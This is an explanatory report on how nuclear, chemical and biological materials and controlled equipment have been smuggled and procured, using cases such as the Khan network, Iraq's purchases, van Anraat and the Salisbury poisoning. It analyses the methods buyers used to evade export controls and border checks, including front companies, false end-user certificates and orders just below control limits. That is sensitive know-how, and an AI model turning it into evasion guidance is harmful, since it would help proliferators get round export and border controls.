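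In early 2006 Georgian officers and the CIA caught Oleg Khinsagov, a Russian, trying to sell weapons-grade uranium in Tbilisi. The Arms Control Association's *HEU Smuggling Sting Raises Security Concerns* traces the operation to an earlier discovery of extensive smuggling in a breakaway region of Georgia. In *100 Grams (and Counting…)*, the journalist Michael Bronner recounts that Khinsagov had the uranium in plastic bags in his pocket, and that the investigators arrived for the final meeting without cash and nearly lost him.

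In March 2010, two Armenians, Sumbat Tonoyan and Hrant Ohanyan, brought 18 grams of highly enriched uranium to Georgia by train from Yerevan. They believed they were showing a sample to a customer who would then buy a larger consignment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2013), an American non-profit organisation, lists the enrichment as 89.4 per cent. Georgian officials said the pair claimed to have got the uranium from Dadaian, who had been arrested at the border in 2003. If so, the authorities did not recover all the material he could get when they caught him.

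The Nuclear Threat Initiative lists one kilogram of highly enriched uranium for the seizure in Chisinau, Moldova, on 29 June 2011. This is probably the amount offered for sale rather than the amount seized, because the IAEA dates the last seizure of a kilogram or more of potential weapons material to 1994.

Police stings uncovered most of these cases, at least among those where the method is known. Georgia set up a special nuclear police unit in 2005 with American help, and it opened 15 investigations over the following years. HeraldNet's *Georgia details nuke investigations* infers that some smugglers had crossed borders undetected, since the sellers already had their goods with them. But police running a sting may let a courier through on purpose, so the 2010 train journey does not prove that a detector failed.

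A sting can catch a seller who is looking for a buyer, because police can pose as one. It is much less likely to catch a courier working for a government or group that has already arranged the transfer. The IAEA describes many traffickers as amateurish or opportunistic, but this may be true of traffickers in general or mainly of those who get caught.

### Polonium in London

In the autumn of 2006, somebody brought polonium-210, a highly radioactive substance, to London and used it to poison Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian security officer and critic of President Putin. British scientists found the polonium in his urine shortly before he died on 23 November. According to RUSI's *The case of the murdered Russian spy in London*, they could easily have missed it. Polonium-210 emits mainly alpha particles, which ordinary radiation monitors do not detect, so a portal monitor built for gamma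 rays and neutrons would have been of little use.

Once investigators knew what to look for, they found traces of contamination in offices, hotels, a football stadium and passenger aircraft, RFE/RL reported. A public inquiry used the trail to reconstruct almost all the movements of two Russians, Andrei Lugovoy and Dmitri Kovtun, and concluded that they had carried out the poisoning. The traces showed two separate attempts, the first on 16 October, according to The New York Review of Books. The Russian government denied any direct involvement.

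Health teams also tested people who had been in the contaminated places. They found internal contamination in 139, about 19 per cent of those tested, though none had taken in enough to make harm likely, according to *Epidemiology of internal contamination with polonium-210 in the London incident, 2006*.

The polonium had a very strong signature, but this did not stop it at the border. The signature became useful only once Litvinenko was dying and specialists had a reason to run an unusual test. This is the most successful kind of later discovery, since it produced a detailed record of who had been where, but it came too late to save him.

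### What the detectors add

Most of the radioactive material that detectors find seems to be accidental: scrap, contaminated goods and lost sources. Finding it is still useful, because melted-down sources can end up in household products and harm people who don't know of the danger. There is much less evidence that detectors find deliberately hidden HEU. A border detector may have contributed to one of the four Black Sea seizures, and the physics gives little reason to expect many more. Plutonium should be easier to detect, but so few people have tried to smuggle it that there is little evidence to confirm this.

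An amateur with a few grams to sell may well avoid a border crossing that has radiation monitors, though no one appears to have measured how often this happens. Cochran and McKinzie thought the monitors might catch an amateur but probably not a sophisticated terrorist.

A smuggler deterred at one crossing can also move to another. The IAEA's *Incident and Trafficking Database (ITDB)* notes that border controls are not equally effective everywhere, and Georgia's government did not control all of its territory. A detour still helps the authorities if it takes longer or requires more accomplices, any of whom might talk to the police. But the police then need informants and undercover officers where the smugglers go, as Georgia had in 2006 and 2010.

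## How did weapons programmes buy controlled equipment abroad?

Radiation detectors help only against someone who already has nuclear material. A government that wants to make its own needs factories, and most of the equipment for them gives off no radiation. To enrich uranium, it may well use gas centrifuges, slim cylinders that spin at about twice the speed of sound to separate out the isotope used in bombs. The government would need thousands of them, along with valves, pumps, power supplies and the machine tools to make the parts.

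In the cases that have come to light, weapons programmes mostly bought controlled equipment from ordinary manufacturers and shipped it as ordinary freight. They lied about who would use it and why, and sometimes about what it was. *Illicit Trafficking Challenges* (Russell and Boureston, 2012) lists ten practices that the purchasing networks of Pakistan, Iraq, Iran, North Korea and others had in common. One is mislabelling shipments, but none involves hiding an object from a scanner or a search.

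A Japanese case suggests why exporters did not need to hide controlled equipment. In 2004 four employees of the Horkos Corporation tried to send advanced machine tools to South Korea, and the tools would then have gone on to North Korea. The employees mislabelled the tools and declared that they needed no export licence. Investigators believed the employees had sent more than 1,000 such machines to 16 countries in this way. Car makers use the same tools, so a customs officer who opened a crate would have had to check the machine's specifications to learn that the declaration was false.

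### The recurring steps

Buyers usually begin by splitting up the purchase, because a furnace or a pump is easier to explain to a licensing officer than a complete enrichment plant, and each seller sees only a small piece of the project. Governments once supplied whole facilities. France, for example, supplied Israel with a reactor and a plant for separating plutonium in the 1950s and 1960s. Albright wrote that by 2001, countries seeking nuclear weapons had had little success in buying complete sensitive plants for two decades and had turned to parts, drawings and materials instead.

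Buyers can also order goods just below the control limits. A control list defines many items by their performance, such as the strength of a steel, and a slightly weaker version may need no licence. *Countering Nuclear Commodity Smuggling* (Spector and Murauskaite, 2014) describes how Iran sought valves below the Nuclear Suppliers Group's limits for use in a reactor at Arak. The group lowered several limits in 2012 in response to such purchases. However, less capable goods have more industrial uses, so each reduction brings more harmless trade under licence.

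The group had already agreed in 2004 that all its members should adopt a catch-all rule. Such a rule lets officials block an unlisted item if it might be intended for a nuclear weapons programme. In principle, this covers equipment that falls below the control limits, but officials still need a reason to suspect the buyer.

Front companies exist largely to remove that reason. UN experts who monitored sanctions on Iran found that Iran had set up a trading company in one supplier country solely to buy embargoed goods. Other firms were shells that might make one purchase and then close.

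The last step was to route the goods through a country with weak controls, or one that would not raise concern when listed on the shipping papers. In one Iranian case, a freight forwarder agreed to change the shipping documents after customs officers had reviewed them. Iran also moved goods within the European Union's internal market to member states that enforced export controls less strictly than the supplier's country did.

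Every purchase also needs a payment, which is harder to disguise from a bank that knows its customer. Spector and Murauskaite cite a case linked to North Korea in which a bank noticed transactions that did not fit its customer's business and reported them in time for the authorities to prevent a major illicit deal. Most governments nevertheless investigated the goods but not the money, according to the UN experts on North Korea.

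There is no good count of such purchases. The FBI had more than 1,500 pending cases of illegal exports in July 2012, and an official from a related agency guessed that 5 to 10 per cent concerned nuclear goods. That would be 75 to 150 known cases in the United States alone. In March 2013 the authorities exposed an operation that had apparently sent some 900 shipments from Germany and India to Iran through Turkey over several years.

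### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan began as a buyer. In the early 1970s he worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German uranium-enrichment company. He went home to Pakistan in December 1975 with copied centrifuge designs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A High-Risk Nuclear Stakeout* (2005). He knew from the designs what to buy and from his job which companies made it. Pakistan placed its first orders in 1976, through its embassies in Europe, with companies that had ties to Urenco.

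By 1987 Khan was selling as well. *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006) names Iran as his first major customer. Iran received designs and sample machines, then in 1994 and 1995 two containers of P1 centrifuges, an older model that Pakistan no longer wanted. In a year, these 500 or so machines could have produced only about a quarter of the uranium for one bomb, but they came with documentation that Iran could use to build more. Khan also offered help to Iraq in late 1990. Iraqi officials suspected a sting and asked for a sample, which they later said never came. North Korea was also a customer and appears to have received designs and a few sample machines.

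Khan's largest sale was to Libya, which agreed in 1997 to pay about $100 million for a complete bomb-making factory. Libya later ordered 10,000 centrifuges of the newer P2 type, which has a steel rotor and enriches uranium faster. Each P2 has roughly 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts. Khan could not supply these from Pakistan's surplus, so his network set out to have them made elsewhere.

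Several of the A. Q. Khan network's suppliers were old acquaintances, businessmen from the Netherlands, Germany and Switzerland who had worked with Urenco and grown rich selling to Pakistan. European firms provided machine tools, furnaces and materials. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East that then made or assembled the centrifuge parts. A Malaysian firm called SCOPE made stationary aluminium components, workshops in Turkey assembled motors and power supplies, and Tradefin, in South Africa, built equipment for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and drawing it out.

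Many of these firms did not know what they were making. SCOPE's owners seemed unaware of the network's activities, but the head of Tradefin admitted to prosecutors that he had known. Turkey and South Africa both belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which helped the network because companies there could buy from other member countries with almost no checks on the end use.

The workshops sent finished parts to Dubai under false end-user certificates, and associates there repackaged them for Libya. B. S. A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman, ran operations from his computer company in the city. Most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through Dubai, some more than once.

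Libya gave up its programme in December 2003 and then provided an account of its purchases that Albright and Hinderstein consider credible. The table shows how much progress the network had made.

| Libya's purchase | What had arrived by December 2003 |
|---|---|
| P1 centrifuges | 20 assembled machines, and components for 200 more |
| 10,000 P2 centrifuges | Many components, but no rotor tubes or bellows, so no complete machines |
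| P2 samples | Two, of which one lacked the coating it needed to work with uranium gas |
| A workshop for making centrifuge parts | Most of the machine tools, furnaces and other equipment |
| Warhead design | Drawings of about 95 to 97 per cent of the weapon |

Libya ordered 10,000 second-generation centrifuges from the network, but Russell and Boureston mistakenly write that the network transferred that many. The difference is important because a plant with that many centrifuges could have made enough uranium for more than ten weapons a year.

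### How the *BBC China* was stopped

In August 2003 British intelligence received a tip about a shipment that would leave the Malaysian factory for Libya. American satellites tracked the cargo, which travelled through Dubai. In early October the American, British, Italian and German authorities diverted the *BBC China*, a German-registered ship, to an Italian port and unloaded five crates of centrifuge components.

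The officers who searched the ship missed many other centrifuge parts on board, which had come from Turkey. These parts continued to Libya, which later handed them over. The ship was under satellite surveillance and in a friendly port, but the officers found only the cargo that had been described to them in advance. The tip ensured that they would search for the Malaysian crates but did not help them recognise the Turkish ones.

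The five crates also held only a small part of the equipment Khan's network was sending to Libya. SCOPE made about 15 per cent of the components intended for the country, and the network had already delivered much of the rest. American, British and international teams who arrived in January 2004 found 500 tons of nuclear equipment to dismantle.

Intelligence services had watched Khan as a buyer since the late 1970s. In 1989, 14 years before the seizure, the CIA learned that he was supplying centrifuge designs and parts to Iran. By April 2000 the Americans and British knew that he was selling enrichment equipment to a customer in the Middle East, probably Libya. In March 2002 they concluded that he had moved his base to Dubai and was manufacturing in Malaysia. The British decided in January 2003 that it would be dangerous to let him continue.

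Former officials disagree about whether they should have acted sooner. Robert Einhorn, who worked on the problem at the State Department until August 2001, told the Los Angeles Times, "We could have stopped the Khan network, as we knew it, at any time." He said those who wanted to keep watching, to remove the whole network later, had prevailed. Others thought the intelligence in 2000 and 2001 was too thin to act on. The US government also needed Pakistan's help, first against the Soviet army in Afghanistan and then against al-Qaeda, and was reluctant to confront its government.

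Waiting allowed the agencies to learn about the factory in Malaysia, and without that knowledge there would have been no seizure. But while they waited, Libya received the warhead design in late 2001 or early 2002, at least 18 months after the agencies had identified the country as a suspected customer. The network also noticed the surveillance and began destroying records in the summer of 2002.

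American officials said that the seizure finally persuaded the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, to give up his weapons programmes. It probably helped, since it gave them direct evidence of a programme that Libya had kept secret. But it was not the only reason, because Gaddafi's son had approached British intelligence in March 2003, seven months before the seizure, and Libya wanted relief from economic sanctions.

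### Iraq's centrifuges

In the late 1980s, Iraq's centrifuge engineers knew they could not yet make parts accurately enough. They decided to buy components for 50 centrifuges from Europe, along with the equipment and materials to make a few thousand more centrifuges at home. They gave drawings of individual components to four companies, two in Germany and one each in Britain and Switzerland. Iraq had ordered machine tools from some of these companies and asked for the components as samples to test what the tools could do, which was a believable request in an ordinary sale.

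Iraqi engineers used similar cover stories to acquire knowledge. In 1989, 22 members of the programme attended a course at Interatom, a German firm that had built centrifuge installations for Urenco. They asked for training in a type of vacuum technology they did not need, knowing that the firm could teach only the type they needed. When Interatom told them so, they pretended to be disappointed and accepted the training it could offer.

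Some suppliers were less likely to ask what their equipment was for because they had a lot of money to lose. H&H Metalform, a German firm with seven employees, had annual sales of about one million Deutschmarks in 1984. In 1987 Iraq gave it a contract worth 27.4 million Deutschmarks for machines to make missile tubes. When banks would not lend H&H the money to start work, an Iraqi company lent it instead and took half ownership of the firm for ten years. H&H later provided missile components, introduced Iraqis to centrifuge experts and acted as their agent for other machines.

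Iraq did receive some of the most sensitive parts. According to Russell and Boureston, Karl Heinz Schaab, a German centrifuge expert, sent a box of rotor samples in 1989 and 20 complete rotors in 1990, the rotors through an Austrian firm. A machine for winding carbon-fibre rotors never arrived because the Security Council imposed an embargo after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990.

These purchases, which export controls had failed to detect, were discovered only through the inspections that followed Iraq's defeat in 1991, up to four years after the orders. German authorities then arrested some of the businessmen.

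### Missile engines from Polish scrapyards

Iraq kept buying weapons equipment under the embargo. The Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion, traced purchases of engines from old Soviet-designed anti-aircraft missiles. Iraq wanted them for the al Samud II, a ballistic missile that exceeded the Security Council's 150-kilometre range limit.

Iraq obtained engines from decommissioned missiles in Poland. Ewex, a front company there backed by Iraqi intelligence, used scrap dealers and other intermediaries to collect them from yards run by the Polish military property agency. Iraq signed four contracts between January 2001 and August 2002. The engines went through Syria, and officials arranged a second route through Jordan in case somebody stopped the shipments bound for Syria. Iraq reportedly also moved other equipment on diplomatic courier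 runs to Moscow.

The Iraq Survey Group estimated that about 280 engines reached Iraq, although one former official put the number at roughly 200. Many were damaged, and the group found no evidence that Iraq had fitted any of them to active missiles. Polish police arrested Ewex officials in 2003 and recovered contracts and shipping documents, but deliveries had begun by June 2001, and no shipment is known to have been intercepted.

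### Aluminium tubes and Pakistani buyers

Russell and Boureston report that North Korea tried to buy 22 tonnes of aluminium pipes from a German company in 2002, and that it imported 2,600 aluminium tubes from Russia. They do not say how either order was discovered. High-strength aluminium is useful for centrifuges but also has many ordinary uses. In 2013, UN experts were still asking for tighter limits on its sale to North Korea.

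Pakistan continued to buy abroad after Khan's arrest in 2004. Between 2005 and 2010 Nadeem Akhtar, a Pakistani living in Maryland, obtained valves, switching equipment and other goods for a Pakistani trading company that was filling government orders. He gave false descriptions and values for the goods, had some delivered to his own homes so that his company would look like the end user, and sent them on through the United Arab Emirates. An American court sentenced him in January 2012.

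More recent charges involve similar methods. Prosecutors allege that five men associated with Business World, a front company in Rawalpindi, bought American goods between September 2014 and October 2019 for the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission and a military research organisation called AERO. HSToday reported that both organisations were on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that exporters generally need a licence to supply. According to a U.S. Department of Justice court document, exporters needed a licence to send the commission even goods that were on no control list, though officials would normally approve licences for those goods.

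Such buyers needed a licence because of who the customer was, so they allegedly hid the customer's name. Disguising the goods would have been of limited use. The indictment became public in January 2020, a few months after the last alleged conduct but more than five years after the first. The five men lived in Pakistan, Canada, Hong Kong and England, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Five Men Indicted for Operating an International Procurement Network*. The charges alone therefore could not bring them before an American court.

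Mohammad Jawaid Aziz, a Pakistani-Canadian, allegedly ran a similar network from Canada for even longer. Prosecutors say that from 2003 to March 2019 his company exported millions of dollars' worth of American goods to organisations working on Pakistan's nuclear weapons, missiles and drones. It allegedly used front companies and third countries to hide the recipients (Davenport, 2025, *Pakistani Man Indicted for Smuggling*). The goods included equipment that would be ordinary in a university laboratory, such as industrial workstations, a centrifugal pump and a device for measuring thermal conductivity (SAN, *Canadian man arrested for smuggling US goods to Pakistan’s nuke program*).

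American officers arrested Aziz on 21 March 2025, when he tried to enter Washington state from Canada. That was six years after the alleged exports ended and about 22 years after they began. If the charges are true, Pakistan had received the equipment years before the arrest.

### Evidence that controls slowed the buyers

Export controls failed to stop many of these purchases, but they may still have made the programmes slower, more expensive or lower in quality. The evidence is strongest for the effect on quality. Spector and Murauskaite cite a former American official who thought that buyers had turned to less regulated goods because supplier countries had become much better at controlling specialised nuclear equipment and the most important dual-use items. Iran's orders for valves below the control limits fit this explanation. So do Iraq's purchases of used engines, since Iraq would hardly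 have collected them from scrap dealers if it had been free to buy new ones. But an inferior part can be good enough, and buyers chose goods below the limits because they expected them to work.

There is less evidence on how much secrecy cost the buyers. The commissions that Khan paid to front companies are a direct measure, and Russell and Boureston report that Pakistan paid inflated prices so that suppliers would overlook licence requirements. Iraq agreed to pay about $1.26 million for 96 of the Polish engines, about $13,000 each, and paid in full despite complaints about damage. Without a legal market price for the engines, nobody can say how much of this was a premium. H&H Metalform expected to keep about a quarter of its large contract as profit, but it had bid 12 million Deutschmarks less than a competitor, so its profit alone does not prove that Iraq paid extra for secrecy.

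Delay is even harder to establish, but the foundry that Iraq wanted for making nuclear weapon parts gives some insight. Two German companies bid about $120 million to build it. Iraq declined, partly because officials feared that construction would reveal the location to Germany and eventually to everyone else, and partly because the cost of the wider project was rising. After 1989, Iraq bought equipment piecemeal, using the German bid as a guide. Fear of exposure slowed the project even though the companies were willing to sell, but nobody seems to have established by how many months.

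Libya's purchase probably took longer than a legal one would have. It ordered the 10,000 centrifuges in the late 1990s, received the first parts in December 2002 and still could not assemble one a year later. Albright and Hinderstein thought it might have needed another four or five years to build the plant. Part of the delay was technical. Tradefin tried and failed to make the steel rotors, which would be difficult for any inexperienced workshop. But Libya depended on inexperienced workshops because established manufacturers could not lawfully sell to it, so the controls and the technical difficulty reinforced each other.

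Khan's network also undid some of the delay that export controls had caused. Its designs let Iran skip difficult stages of research, and Albright and Hinderstein doubt that Iran could have developed centrifuge enrichment without them. By 2013 Iran, North Korea and Pakistan could make much of their own equipment. But all three were still trying to buy certain materials and components abroad, including some that Iran and North Korea apparently could not make, and refusing to sell these could still delay their programmes.

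## Why are chemical and biological items hard to detect at a border?

A government needs hundreds of tonnes of precursor chemicals to make chemical weapons, too much to hide in a suitcase. But many precursors also have civilian uses, so a buyer can ship them openly and lie only about who will use them, as Iraq did with its nuclear equipment. An assassin needs very little poison, and a laboratory can grow its supply from a single living culture. Either can fit in a pocket, and neither gives off radiation that a border detector would pick up.

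### How Iraq bought its chemicals

Iraq bought about 95 per cent of the precursors for its chemical weapons abroad, according to *Iraq’s procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), a report by UNMOVIC, the UN inspectors who checked its disarmament. Until the mid-1980s there were no international controls on dual-use chemicals, so Iraq had little reason for secrecy. Its agencies opened bank accounts, negotiated directly with suppliers and signed contracts, and the suppliers normally arranged shipping. Foreign contractors designed most of the production plants, though not specifically for weapons.

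The inspectors counted more than 200 foreign suppliers of major items for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes between the mid-1970s and 1990. Some suppliers knew what their goods were for, almost certainly including the company that sold Iraq about 6,500 rockets with warheads designed specifically for the nerve agent sarin. A chemical manufacturer could more easily believe it was selling to an ordinary customer, because Iraq's state organisation for oil refineries and gas handled contracts for the chemical weapons programme.

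In 1984 a UN mission confirmed the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq War. Several governments then began to require export licences for certain precursors, and in 1985 the countries that became the Australia Group began coordinating these rules. Iraq's chemical weapons programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and Iraq later acknowledged that the controls had significantly affected the programme.

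Iraq responded by switching many of its orders to companies in countries with no licensing system or one not yet fully in place. It tried to buy more of some items than it needed, in case supplies became harder to get. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*, it also tried to buy foreign companies for their technology. Brokers in third countries provided end-user certificates and had goods shipped through several places, so that manufacturers never dealt with an Iraqi firm. Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors in this way, including several hundred tonnes of one key chemical bought with a false end-user certificate.

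As with diverted servers, customs officers could hardly have discovered the false customer by opening these consignments. The quantity would not have looked odd either, since chemical plants routinely order by the tonne.

The long supply chains cost Iraq more, although UNMOVIC doesn't say how much more. They also left records with suppliers, banks and transit countries. After 1991, inspectors used suppliers' data to identify dozens of pieces of chemical equipment that Iraq had not declared. Iraq didn't know exactly what the inspectors had learned, and in many cases it named suppliers they had never heard of.

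### Frans van Anraat

Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman, bought thiodiglycol in the United States and Japan and resold it through several companies, according to the International Crimes Database's *Public Prosecutor v. Frans Cornelis Adrianus van Anraat*. Thiodiglycol has ordinary uses in inks and dyes, but it is also a precursor of mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs.

The Hague Court of Appeal's 2007 judgment, quoted in the European Court of Human Rights' *Van Anraat v. the Netherlands* (2010), lists 20 shipments that Van Anraat supplied between 1985 and early 1988. They totalled at least 1,116 tonnes, an average of about 56 tonnes each. The Hague court put his share of Iraq's thiodiglycol between 1980 and 1988 at 38 per cent or more. UNMOVIC does not name suppliers, but its figure of more than 1,000 tonnes bought through intermediaries probably includes many of these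 shipments.

The timing of Van Anraat's shipments matters more than his share of the supply for judging the export controls. Iraq's other suppliers of thiodiglycol had stopped by the end of 1984, and the court noted that many, if not all, had pulled out as international pressure grew. Van Anraat's first shipment arrived around the summer of 1985, and from then on Iraq depended on him completely for the chemical. Before that, Iraq seems to have gone several months without a delivery, though it may have had stocks.

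The pressure had removed every supplier but one, van Anraat, and he delivered enough for Iraq to continue its gas attacks at almost full force. But relying on one supplier made Iraq vulnerable. If the authorities had stopped him in 1985, they might have seriously disrupted Iraq's production of mustard gas, at least until it found another supplier.

Instead, he first stood trial in 2005, and a Dutch court convicted him that December, more than 17 years after his last shipment. An appeal court sentenced him to 17 years in prison for complicity in war crimes, specifically mustard gas attacks in 1987 and 1988 on Iranian territory and on Kurds in northern Iraq. Both courts acquitted him of complicity in genocide. The appeal judges found he knew Iraq could and would use the weapons against its enemies, according to *Genocide v. war crimes in the Van Anraat appeal*. The Dutch law firm Prakken d'Oliveira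 reported that a court later confirmed he must also compensate victims. By the time of his conviction, Iraq's attacks with mustard gas and other weapons had killed thousands of civilians.

### The poisonings in Salisbury and Kuala Lumpur

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal and his daughter Yulia collapsed in Salisbury, in southern England. Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of treason in Russia, had come to Britain in a prisoner exchange. At his house they had touched a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, but both survived.

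A public inquiry attributed the attack to two Russian agents who used the names Alexander Petrov and Ruslan Boshirov, with support from a third, and concluded that the Russian president must have approved it (Hughes, 2025, *Report into the death of Dawn Sturgess*). Russia denies any connection.

The published findings give more detail about where the poison was than about how it crossed the border. The Novichok came from Russia, according to Chemistry World's *Public inquiry into death of Dawn Sturgess from Novichok poisoning concludes*. The British radio station Coast FM reported the finding that the two men flew from Moscow to London and then took it to Salisbury. Cameras photographed them in the arrival lanes at Gatwick Airport. Police later found traces of Novichok in the London hotel room the men had left for the last time on the morning of the attack. Hughes considered this compelling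 evidence that they had the poison before they used it. It must therefore have entered Britain by that morning, but the hotel traces do not establish who brought it across the border.

The British authorities learned of the Salisbury attack only when its victims fell ill. Doctors first suspected an opiate overdose, which has similar symptoms and was much more common there. By the evening, police and doctors were considering a chemical attack, but the two men caught a flight to Moscow at 22:30. Specialists then identified the Novichok in blood and other samples. Investigators did not test the hotel room until early May, two months after the men left.

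More of the poison was still in the area. On 30 June Dawn Sturgess, a 44-year-old woman from Salisbury, collapsed in the nearby town of Amesbury after using the contents of a small bottle that her partner had found and mistaken for perfume. She died on 8 July, and he became seriously ill but survived. The bottle had been in or around Salisbury for almost four months without the authorities knowing. Hughes wrote that even a small quantity of its contents could have killed many thousands of people.

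In Amesbury, the police officers at the scene decided it was a drug overdose. The paramedics, one of whom had attended the Skripals in March, suspected a nerve agent, but the police view prevailed. If trained people could make this mistake with a gravely ill patient in front of them, a customs officer would have had very little chance of recognising the poison in its bottle. Like the polonium in London in 2006, the poison left traces that investigators could use once they knew what to look for.

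In February 2017 Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after being attacked with VX, an older nerve agent, at Kuala Lumpur's airport. Hughes cites a calculation that a lethal dose of VX is about as much as eight grains of sand. Malaysian police identified the poison within two weeks, but no official finding seems to have established whether somebody brought it into the country or made it there, so the killing is weak evidence about border controls.

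### Iraq's bacteria

The bacteria for Iraq's biological weapons programme came from foreign suppliers, and the purchases appear to have been largely lawful. The growth media (the nutrients in which bacteria multiply) and most of the production equipment also came from foreign suppliers. The ministries of agriculture, health and oil bought some of the laboratory equipment and materials, and an import agency that also served the weapons programme acted as a front company.

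No international controls covered dual-use biological items until the mid-1980s. The biological controls UNMOVIC describes from later in the decade applied to equipment and technology rather than cultures. A supplier could therefore have sent bacteria to an apparently civilian laboratory without breaking an international rule. A customs officer who tested the parcel would have found that its contents matched the shipping papers, because the misuse came after delivery.

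The controls on equipment had more effect. Iraq tried and failed to buy fermentation equipment for a dedicated biological weapons plant. It then took much of the equipment it needed from civilian facilities that had bought it earlier for legitimate purposes, and also used a foot-and-mouth vaccine plant that a foreign contractor had built. The refusals forced Iraq to improvise but did not stop it from producing biological weapons.

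The growth media eventually helped to expose Iraq's offensive programme. Inspectors found original packaging in Iraq and traced it to a supplier, who told them which media Iraq had bought and how much. The inspectors used these figures to press Iraq, which reluctantly disclosed parts of the programme in 1995.

### Undeclared samples from researchers

American prosecutors have recently charged several Chinese researchers over biological material that they or their colleagues allegedly carried or mailed into the United States without declaring it properly.

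| Researcher | Material | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yunqing Jian, University of Michigan | *Fusarium graminearum*, a fungus that attacks cereal crops | Pleaded guilty to smuggling and false statements in November 2025; five months in custody |
| Chengxuan Han, on her way to a post at Michigan | Mostly tiny worms used in research, and plasmids, which are pieces of DNA found naturally in bacteria | Pleaded no contest to smuggling and false statements in 2025; three months in custody |
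| Xu Bai, Fengfan Zhang and Zhiyong Zhang, University of Michigan | The same shipments from Han | Charges dismissed in February 2026 |
| Youhuang Xiang, Indiana University | DNA from *E. coli* bacteria | Pleaded guilty to smuggling; sentenced in April 2026 to more than four months in prison |

When the Justice Department announced the charges against Jian in June 2025, it said that scientific literature classed the fungus as "a potential agroterrorism weapon". MCAC, a Maryland government centre, carried the announcement in *2 Chinese nationals charged with smuggling ‘potential agroterrorism’ fungus into US* (2025). The fungus causes billions of dollars in losses worldwide each year, and its toxins can harm people and livestock, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty and is Sentenced for Smuggling*. But it is already common in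 American fields, according to Michigan Public's *Chinese scientist pleads guilty in US smuggling case* (2025).

Jian admitted smuggling and lying to investigators, but prosecutors dropped the conspiracy charge and nobody proved a plan to damage crops. At the sentencing, the prosecutor spoke of "devastating harm" but did not explain how it would happen. He told the judge, "I don't have evidence that she had evil intent", and said he had no evidence of good intentions either. Roger Innes, an Indiana University scientist who reviewed the evidence for the defence, saw no risk to farmers or anyone else. Innes was working for one side, but the judge also gave Jian a sentence far below the two years that prosecutors wanted.

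The judge in Han's case said, "From what I can tell, this material was not a threat at all," according to Michigan Public's *Judge says 3 months in jail are enough for Chinese scientist* (2025). The three Michigan scholars had spent more than three months in jail when the Justice Department asked the court to drop their charges. White (2026) reported in *China’s government intervenes to show Michigan scientists were carrying worms* that their lawyers credited the Chinese government's intervention and that prosecutors would not comment. The dismissal therefore leaves open whether the charges would have held up in court.

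Xiang's case is harder to assess. *IU Biology Researcher Pleads Guilty to Smuggling E. coli DNA from China* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Indiana, 2026) quotes officials who called the material dangerous, including one who said Xiang had concealed *E. coli*. He admitted to receiving DNA from the bacterium, and that DNA cannot infect anyone or multiply by itself. The officials cited no scientific assessment of what this DNA could do.

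The authorities stopped some of the material in these cases. They caught Jian's boyfriend, Zunyong Liu, with small samples of the fungus at Detroit's airport in 2024, and American agents intercepted a package that Jian had asked a colleague in China to send. Prosecutors charged Liu as well, but he is in China and unlikely to return for a trial.

Xiang's parcel, which was declared as clothing, reached him in March 2024. Investigators later found it odd that a science and technology company would send clothing. But the FBI did not begin looking into shipments to people at his university until November 2025, 20 months later. Xiang then admitted that the declaration was false when customs officers questioned him at an airport.

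The people in these cases were working scientists who may simply have wanted to avoid delays. Jian wrote that she broke the rules because she was under pressure to produce results. One defence lawyer thought Han had probably mislabelled her packages so that inspectors would not hold them up. We can learn little from these cases, or from the arrests of amateur uranium sellers, about how often a more careful smuggler would be caught. The cases also partly reflect where the authorities were looking, since the Indiana investigation began with suspicious shipments from China.

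### Why limits on quantity fail for living samples

Stopping part of a chemical shipment reduces how much chemical agent the buyer can make from it. If officials had stopped nine-tenths of van Anraat's thiodiglycol, Iraq would have received about 112 tonnes instead of 1,116, and could have made only about a tenth as much mustard gas from it.

A living sample can be grown after arrival. A single bacterium becomes about a billion after 30 doublings, so the amount the recipient ends up with depends almost entirely on their laboratory rather than on how much crossed the border.

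The same interdiction rate therefore gives much less protection. Suppose officials have a 90 per cent chance of stopping any one sample, and somebody sends ten independently. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, and one may be enough. For the same reason, a rule that exempted small quantities would do little to control a dangerous organism. The United States requires a permit to bring in *Fusarium graminearum*, so even the small samples in Jian's case were illegal without one.

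The recipient still needs a sample that survives the journey, and the skill and equipment to grow it. One of the defence lawyers said Han's worms had a limited lifespan. If the sample is DNA, a laboratory has to put it into a living cell before the cell can copy it. A flask of bacteria is not enough to make a weapon, so Iraq also needed production equipment and large amounts of growth media.

Unlike the organisms grown with them, growth media and fermenters do not reproduce, so governments can still limit how much a buyer gets, or at least notice unusually large orders. These measures won't help against someone who needs only a small culture, but a military programme has to buy in bulk or take equipment from civilian plants, as Iraq did.

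## What does diplomatic immunity protect from inspection?

Customs officers have the legal power to open nearly all cargo, though they open very little of it. One exception is the diplomatic bag, a marked package of official diplomatic items, of any size, which the receiving country may not open or detain. According to *"Opening" Pandora's Box* (Nelson, 1988), most bags are canvas sacks that hold things like classified documents, passports, government seals and coding equipment. With the help of a diplomat willing to break the rules, a smuggler can use a bag to move goods without a false customs declaration.

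### What the Vienna Convention allows

The rules come from the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, which has 193 parties (United Nations, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*). Under Article 27, a diplomatic bag "shall not be opened or detained" (Centre for International Law, *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, 1961). The same article requires visible external marks on the packages and limits their contents to diplomatic documents and articles for official use.

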